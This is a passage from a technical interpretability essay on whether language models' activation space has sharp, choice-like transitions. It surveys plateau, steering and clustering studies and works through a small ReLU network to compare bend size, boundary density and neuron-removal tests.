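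Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to this question with stricter controls and six newer models. They built directions for concepts such as gender from the average difference between matched prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home"). For each direction, they found the angle at which the response passed a threshold, then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. If only the overall size of a perturbation mattered, an exponent p fitted to these angles would be 2. The median was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the fitted formula gives

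sin(mixture's angle) = sin(single direction's angle) × 2^(1/2 − 1/p),

so with p = 2.3 the mixture has to go only about 5 percent further. This is evidence that models treat some directions specially, but the effect is small. It also says little about sharp edges, because a straight line passes a threshold too.

Janiak and colleagues report similar transitions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", Google's family of open models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations from short prompts towards chosen directions instead of moving between two prompts, so the two results can both be right, and the exception remains unexplained.

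The most thorough replication is by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved along circles through pairs of activations, keeping the activation's length constant, and measured how fast the activations a few layers later changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the later activations changed slowly near each real activation and quickly in between. This is close to the criterion above, although they measured the change after a few middle layers and not at the model's final output.

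### Where the steepness comes from

A sharp change in a model's behaviour can come from the output layer alone, rather than from the neurons. A softmax converts the scores of candidate next tokens into probabilities, which depend on the gaps between those scores. Suppose one token's score relative to another's rises steadily from −10 to 10 along a path, and no other token matters. Its probability then rises from 10 to 90 percent within the middle 22 percent of the path, although nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Studies of steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, find the same shape. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a 2025 paper on how prompts and steering combine, models steering as a steady shift in log-odds, which gives an S-shaped change in behaviour with a predictable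 transition point. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also finds that the probability of a concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve.

This can't explain the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found, because they measured the output before the softmax. But it is a serious concern for any study that measures only probabilities or the chosen word.

Normalisation before each block can also make the change sharper in the middle of a path between two activations. If the two are perpendicular and equal in length, their midpoint is about 29 percent shorter than either, so a small step there turns the normalised vector twice as far as the same step at either end. A factor of two is far from enough to produce a sharp edge, but later layers could amplify it.

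Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tested several explanations for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. When they kept the activations from becoming unusually short along the path, the plateaus still appeared. The plateaus were also almost unchanged in a version of the model that another group had retrained to work without normalisation layers. Normalisation may still contribute in ordinary models, since the activations in later layers did become shorter near the edge of a plateau.

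Attention was another possible cause of the sharp transition. It uses a softmax to determine how much each token draws on the others, so a head could switch fairly abruptly from one token to another. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this by fixing the output of every attention block at its average over the path. The curves changed little, but the plateaus disappeared when they did the same to the MLPs. In this model, then, the transition depends on the MLPs, which also contain the neurons.

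The transition sharpened gradually. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the edge sharper, and the MLPs' Jacobians were largest near the edge in layer after layer. These effects roughly multiply. If every layer stretched distances around the edge by 10 percent more than elsewhere, 30 layers would stretch them about 17 times as much. Consistent with this, Finlayson and colleagues found that the speed along the path distinguished real activations from artificial ones over several layers but not over a single layer. A steep transition can therefore exist without any steep component, as with the repeated ramp.

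This still doesn't establish that neuron switches cause the transition, because GPT-2's smooth neurons have no activation boundaries in the strict sense. Shinkle and Heimersheim counted sign changes instead and found a moderate increase in their density at the edge, but no increase for a pair of prompts without plateaus. This fits the view of boundary density as a rough guide to where a function changes quickly. However, counting sign changes doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the MLP's curve, and fixing an MLP's whole output removes both. A more direct experiment would hold each neuron's on/off state fixed along the path, let everything else vary, and check whether the jump remains. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest the OPT family of language models, whose MLPs use ReLU, for future work on boundaries.

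### Paths through activations that no text produces

Points in the middle of a path between two activations may be unlike any activation the model computes from text. Novak and colleagues found that image classifiers are less sensitive near their training data than away from it. A high speed in the middle of the path could therefore be a sign that the points there are unusual for the model, a possibility Shinkle and Heimersheim raise themselves.

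As a control, Finlayson and colleagues also tested artificial activations. They drew some from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and made others by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. Paths between these also pass through unfamiliar activations, but they showed no barrier of high speed in the middle. A random pair of real activations has a higher barrier than a random pair of artificial ones 94 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) similarly found no plateaus around activations that they assembled from a sparse autoencoder's features.

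So moving away from the data is not enough to produce a sharp transition. The model has learned to separate activations that text produces. But the edge between them may still lie in a gap where no real activation falls, and then we learn little from its exact position, as with a ramp in a data gap.

### Whether crossing an edge amounts to a choice

Researchers can use steering to test whether these regions matter to a model's behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector that shifts Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Along this direction they found two low-speed zones, and the model's top prediction was usually an English token in the first and a Chinese one in the second. They then adjusted the vector's length for each activation so that the steered activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring zone.

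On web text not used for tuning, the method gave a Chinese token 77.9 percent of the time and a token clearly from another script 6.6 percent of the time. The best single length gave 74.8 and 8.2 percent. The improvement is modest, but the method chose each length from the speed profile alone, without using the predicted words, so the result is better evidence for a link between the regions and behaviour than a map of the regions would be.

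Their refusal experiment looks even more like a choice. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved one activation, at the first token of the answer, into a zone where they had found the activations of refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations of later tokens also tended to lie in that zone. An ordinary explanation for this persistence is that the model generates each token from the text so far, so a refusal is likely to continue once it has begun. Moving the activation equally far in a direction that doesn't reach the refusal zone would help show whether crossing the edge, rather than the size of the move, caused the refusal.

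Other edges seem to come from the form of the input. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the internal activations of six models for numbers such as 8, 9, 10 and 11. In every model, the activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict, and the same was true at 100. Yet the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not report whether a number had one digit or two. The effect did not appear between hot and cold temperatures, which differ in meaning but not in how the numbers are written. Cacioli measured distances between separate inputs, not speed along a path, but the same caution applies to both methods. A model can place two groups of inputs far apart because they are written differently, without using the distinction to answer anything.

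Some paths also lead through meaningful intermediate answers. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 to count the fruits in a sentence that repeats "apple" four times. They gradually reduced the weight of the four "apple" tokens in the attention calculation, as if each word lasted for less time. The model's preferred answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities changed smoothly in between. Across 200 such tasks, models gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers, compared with the one that a strictly discrete reading predicts.

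This doesn't contradict the sharp transitions, because Marro and colleagues followed a different kind of path and measured probabilities. It shows that the space between two inputs can contain more than two outcomes. A path from "four" to "one" might cross three edges, each too wide to count as sharp. We therefore have to measure relative steepness on the particular path and can't assume it for every distinction a model makes.

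### Other ways to divide activation space

Two other papers from 2026 also divide activation space into regions, but they define the edges without reference to how fast the output changes.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters to 100 million activations from each of two models. Many clusters had a recognisable theme, such as films or emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B most covered broad themes, while in Gemma-2-2B, with a larger number of clusters, they were mainly narrow and often centred on a single token. The researchers chose the number of clusters and fitted them without using the model's output. Each activation belongs to each cluster with some probability, so the borders are gradual by construction.

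Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define regions by the model's output instead. A model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, which divides the final activations into convex cells, one for each top-scoring token. To label an activation from an earlier layer, they pass it through the remaining layers with attention to all other tokens cut off, and use the top-scoring token as the label. They extend the theory of linear regions to smooth models by replacing each smooth activation function with a ReLU network that approximates it on a given dataset.

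The result is a label for the individual activation, although they describe it as a label for the activation's linear region. A linear region can contain several classes, as Zhang and Wu found for handwritten digits, so two activations in the same region can get different labels. The edges between labels are class boundaries.

| | What a region contains | What happens at its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Activations around a low point in speed | Later activations change fastest |
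| Shafran and colleagues | Activations that one Gaussian fits best | Another Gaussian fits better, whatever the output does |
| Ma and Wolfinger | Activations with the same top token when context is cut off | The top token changes, at any speed |

These edges can fall in different places. If another token's score slowly overtakes the top token's, the label changes where the speed is low. If a sharp transition makes the most likely token much more likely, the speed is high but the label stays the same. A cluster border may coincide with neither a label change nor a sharp transition.

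The clusters are still relevant to the output. Shafran and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, moving an activation towards a cluster's centre steered the model better than using a sparse autoencoder's features. Measuring the speed along paths between the centres of neighbouring clusters would show which clusters are separated by a sharp transition and which are only convenient divisions of a gradual change.

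## A worked example in which the criteria disagree

The tests described so far measure different things, so they can give different verdicts on the same boundary. A network with one input and six neurons is enough to show this:

f(x) = 10 ReLU(x + 0.05) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.05) + 0.1 ReLU(x − 0.9) + 5 ReLU(x − 3) + 8 ReLU(x + 1.00) − 8 ReLU(x + 0.99).

Suppose the inputs form two clusters, with half spread evenly between −1.2 and −0.8 and the other half between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose also that output changes below 0.1 don't matter.

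The first two neurons form a ramp, which raises the output by 1 between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05. The last two form a smaller step, which raises the output by 0.08 between x = −1 and x = −0.99. The shallow neuron is the one that switches at x = 0.9, and the far neuron is the one that switches at x = 3. The output is 0 up to x = −1, 0.08 from −0.99 to −0.05, and 1.08 from 0.05 to 0.9. It rises slowly after that, reaching 1.11 at x = 1.2.

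### Bends, counts and steepness

The function's slope changes at all six boundaries. *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models* (2022) proves that a network of this kind has exactly as many corners as neurons if the neurons switch at different points and none of their weights is zero. Testing whether the slopes on either side of a boundary are exactly equal therefore rules out none of the six.

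Ranking the boundaries by the size of the bend puts the ramp's two first (10 each), then the step's (8 each), the far neuron's (5) and the shallow neuron's (0.1). The far neuron ranks well above the shallow one, although no input lies near its boundary at x = 3. The shallow neuron's boundary splits the right-hand cluster, with a quarter of the inputs below it and three quarters above. But the neuron adds at most 0.03 to the output, and a single straight line fits f across the cluster to within 0.004.

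A path from −1.2 to 1.2 crosses five boundaries. Two are in the left-hand cluster, one is in the right-hand cluster and two are in the gap, which is four times as wide as either cluster. Boundary density is therefore 5 per unit length in the left-hand cluster, 2.5 in the right-hand cluster and 1.25 in the gap. Someone who assumed that the important transition is where boundaries are densest would pick the left-hand cluster, where the output never changes by more than 0.08.

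Absolute deviation does better. It is 0.53 along the whole path. Deleting the ramp lowers it to 0.06, while deleting the other four neurons raises it slightly, to 0.58. Relative steepness gives the same result, since the output moves at speed 10 on the ramp and at an average of at most 0.07 on either side, a ratio of about 144. The ramp is the only transition that resembles a choice, because no other is sharp, large enough to matter and free of inputs in the middle.

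If the network answers "yes" when f(x) is above 0.5, the class boundary is at x = −0.008. That point is between the ramp's two boundaries, where f is affine and no neuron switches. Each input in the data would get the same answer under any threshold between 0.08 and 1.08, so the data don't determine where on the ramp the answer changes.

### Fixing one neuron at a time

The table shows the largest change in f over all the inputs when we replace a neuron's ReLU. "Fixed on", "fixed off" and "affine fit" are the replacements used in removal studies. The affine fit minimises the average squared error over the two clusters. In the last two rows, we replace the ReLUs of both neurons in a pair at once.

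| Neuron | Switches at | Bend | Fixed on | Fixed off | Affine fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, start | −0.05 | 10 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1.05 |
| Ramp, end | 0.05 | −10 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1.05 |
| Shallow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Far | 3 | 5 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Step, start | −1 | 8 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 1.13 |
| Step, end | −0.99 | −8 | 1.68 | 17.52 | 1.16 |
| Both ramp neurons | | | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
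| Both step neurons | | | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Fixing the far neuron in the on state causes the largest change in the table, even though its boundary is irrelevant to every input. The neuron is always off on the data, so fixing it on adds a linear function, 5(x − 3), to the network. The affine fit avoids this mistake because the best fit to a neuron that is always off is zero.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a similar case in a small language model that was choosing between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they took on other questions also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed a roughly constant signal from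 these neurons, and there was no sign that they distinguished one question from another.

The affine fit still gives the wrong result for the step. When each neuron is tested alone, the step's neurons look slightly more important than the ramp's, with errors of 1.13 and 1.16 compared with 1.05 for the ramp's.

### Neurons that cancel

The step's two neurons have large effects in opposite directions. When only the first is fixed on, f(−1.2) falls by 1.6, and when only the second is fixed on, it rises by 1.68. When both are fixed on, it changes by just 0.08.

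Neuroscientists know this pattern from brain lesions, where a second injury sometimes restores behaviour that the first one disrupted. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a few such pairs of lesions in a small network that played Space Invaders. In the same network, deleting one neuron with all its connections barely affected the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

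They recommend Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over many combinations of other deletions. That wouldn't help with the step. In a network with one hidden layer, the effects of fixing several neurons add up, so a neuron's effect is the same whatever else we have fixed. The first step neuron would still score −1.6 at x = −1.2. We have to look at the combined effect of the pair instead.

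The effects are additive, so the single-neuron results are enough here without another experiment, provided we keep their signs and record them for each input. The table doesn't show the cancellation because it lists only the sizes of the effects.

Averaging signed effects over inputs causes a different problem, because positive and negative effects often cancel across a dataset. *AtP* (2024), which describes a fast way to estimate the effects of a language model's components, averages the sizes of effects for this reason. With an affine fit, the effects always cancel exactly, because the errors of a least-squares line with an intercept average to zero. The right order is to add the signed effects within a group at each input, take the size of the total, and then average over inputs.

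In deeper networks, the joint effect of several neurons need not equal the sum of their separate effects, although it is sometimes close. Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for two-step questions in three language models. Of 2,112 pairs, only 22 had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum. On average, though, a subset's effect was about 20 percent smaller than the sum.

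### Neurons that can replace each other

Testing neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that matter. For neuron outputs a and b equal to 0 or 1, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes a logical OR. When both are 1, setting only one of them to 0 leaves the result at 1, so each looks unnecessary, but setting both to 0 changes the result to 0.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses an OR of this kind to show how results depend on the direction of a test. Corrupting one component at a time in a normal run misses both a and b, while restoring one at a time in a corrupted run finds both. With an AND, corrupting finds both and restoring misses both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither direction alone can recover every component of both kinds of gate.

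Redundancy of this sort seems common. One of Yavuz's questions about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba", and in one model four of the 12 were enough. Across the three models, the full group reversed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common each reversed it alone. These subsets contain only neurons selected for their effect on each question, so there may be others outside the group.

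Our six neurons have only 64 subsets, but 30 neurons have over a billion, so we need a way to choose groups in a larger network. Plate and colleagues' criterion for merging neurons works well here because it selects exactly the ramp's pair and the step's pair.

Merging the ramp's two neurons, however, would change the output by twice our tolerance. The two neurons are in the same state for every input, because no input falls between their boundaries, and their outputs are almost perfectly correlated. The rule would therefore replace them with a single neuron of slope about 0.94. This lowers f(0.8) from 1.08 to about 0.88 and makes the output vary steadily across the right-hand cluster. So a rule based on the frequency of switching would remove the network's one sharp transition.

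It also helps to choose the groups on one set of inputs and test them on another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) does this with two groups of attention heads, one that pushes a language model towards an answer and one that pushes against it. It tests heads individually to assign them to groups, then removes each group separately and both together on 500 new prompts.

### How small is negligible, and how steep is sharp

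We can ignore the step if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05, because removing both its neurons shifts the output by up to 0.08. The step divides the left-hand cluster into inputs with output 0 and inputs with output 0.08, with only 2.5 percent of the cluster in between. On a path from −1.2 to −0.8, its relative steepness is infinite, since the output is flat on both sides. Apart from its height, the step has all the properties that made the ramp look like a choice.

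Whether 0.08 is small depends on how the output is used. If any f(x) above 0.04 counted as "yes", the step would determine the answer for half of the inputs near −1, and the ramp would never change an answer.

Errors from separate removals can also add up. Fixing the shallow neuron off changes the output by at most 0.03, and fixing the step's neurons off changes it by at most 0.08. Doing both lowers f(1.2) by 0.11, which is over the limit. Fixing the step's neurons on instead keeps the total at 0.08, because the two changes then affect different clusters. Applying the tolerance to all removals so far is safer than applying it to each one separately.

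How sharp a transition looks depends on the spacing of the measurements and the length of the path, so a claim that it is sharp is incomplete without both. Measured only at −1.2, 0 and 1.2, f is 0, 0.58 and 1.11, which is almost a straight line. With 50 evenly spaced points, the ramp is obvious, but the step's measured slope is at most about 1.6 instead of 8 because the step is narrower than the spacing. On a path from −0.04 to 0.04, the ramp itself is a straight line. In this example, we could say that the output moves by 1 within 0.1 units of input, on a path 2.4 units long between two real inputs.

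### What another network would learn

Refitting gives yet another ranking. The ramp lies in a gap in the data, so another network fitted to the same data need not have corners in the same places. For example, a ramp that rises steadily from x = −0.8 to x = 0.8 has a slope of only 0.625 but produces the same output as ours for every input in the data.

Training with a penalty on large weights would favour the gentle version. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) shows that, for very wide networks with one input, such training essentially minimises the total amount by which the slope changes. That total is 20 for our ramp and 1.25 for the gentle one. The penalty doesn't always determine the shape, though. In one of the paper's examples, networks with 20 and 100 neurons fit the same ten points with the same minimal penalty, but one changes slope abruptly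 where the other changes gradually.

The data constrain the boundaries inside the clusters more tightly, because a network that fits the data to within 0.001 has to reproduce the small rise near x = −1 and the slight change of slope near 0.9. By this test, the boundaries that matter least are the most reproducible, and the ramp's corners are arbitrary.

### Filling the gap

Fixing both ramp neurons on or off shifts the output for one of the clusters by 1, but the affine fit (1 + x)/2 can replace the whole ramp with an error of at most 0.1. This works because there are only two clusters, which a linear function can separate. The ramp gives every input in a cluster the same value, whereas the line's output varies by 0.2 within each cluster.

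We now keep the weights fixed and change the inputs. The table gives the share of inputs that fall on the ramp's slope and the largest error from replacing the ramp with the best straight line.

| Inputs | Share on the slope | Largest error of best line |
|---|---|---|
| The two clusters | 0% | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly from −1.2 to 1.2 | 4.2% | 0.46 |
| Spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 | 50% | 0.17 |
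| Spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 | 100% | 0 |

The ramp acts like a choice for the two clusters, and mostly still does when inputs fill the gap evenly. From −0.1 to 0.1 it is better described as a graded response that levels off at both ends, and in the last row it is linear.

The rows rank differently in the two columns. The nonlinearity is hardest to replace in the second row, but the ramp there is already slightly less like a choice than in the first.

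### More inputs and more layers

Suppose we add a second input y and feed f(x) into a later neuron, so that the network outputs ReLU(f(x) − y). The six old boundaries become vertical lines in the (x, y) plane. The new neuron's boundary is the graph y = f(x), which has a corner wherever it crosses one of those lines. Rolnick and Körding proved that boundaries bend in this way for networks in general.

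The size of the bend now varies along each old neuron's boundary. On the line x = −0.05, where the ramp begins, the bend is 10 for y below 0.08 and zero for y above 0.08, where the new neuron is off. Along a left-to-right path at y = 0.5, the output stays flat across that line and starts to rise at x = −0.008, where the new neuron switches on. The point that was not on an activation boundary in the small network is on one in the deeper network.

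The bend formula still works at any one point, but a neuron no longer has a single bend, so we have to say where on the boundary we measured it and how many inputs are nearby.

A path between the clusters can also avoid the steep part of the function. On the straight line from (−0.9, 0) to (1, 0), the output rises by 10 per unit of distance along the ramp. If we instead raise y to 2, move across, and then lower y again, the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. In one dimension every path between the clusters has to cross the ramp, but in more dimensions we can call a transition sharp only along particular paths. The most relevant paths are those that stay close to real inputs.

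Pairs of cancelling neurons can also become more important. Consider 100 ReLU(x + 0.01y) − 100 ReLU(x). Except in a narrow band around x = 0, this equals 0 when x is negative and y when x is positive, so the sign of x determines whether the pair blocks or passes y. When y = 1, the output jumps almost at once from 0 to 1 as x passes zero, but when y = 0, it stays at 0. Fixing both neurons on or off changes the output by as much as y, so the group test distinguishes this pair from our harmless step.

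Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often produces such pairs, with nearly equal incoming weights and large, opposite outgoing weights. Most of their evidence comes from small networks with smooth activation functions. They also give a ReLU example, which is the pair above with its sign reversed, but how often ReLU networks learn such pairs is still an open question.

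In a deep network, a single neuron's effects along different paths can also cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examined a first-layer neuron in a digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3". They divided its effect among the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score. The positive and negative contributions were each about as large as for digits whose scores the neuron strongly affected, but they cancelled. A change in a later neuron's state could upset that balance, so if a test of the first-layer neuron alone finds a small effect, the effect may stay small only while the later neurons' states don't change.
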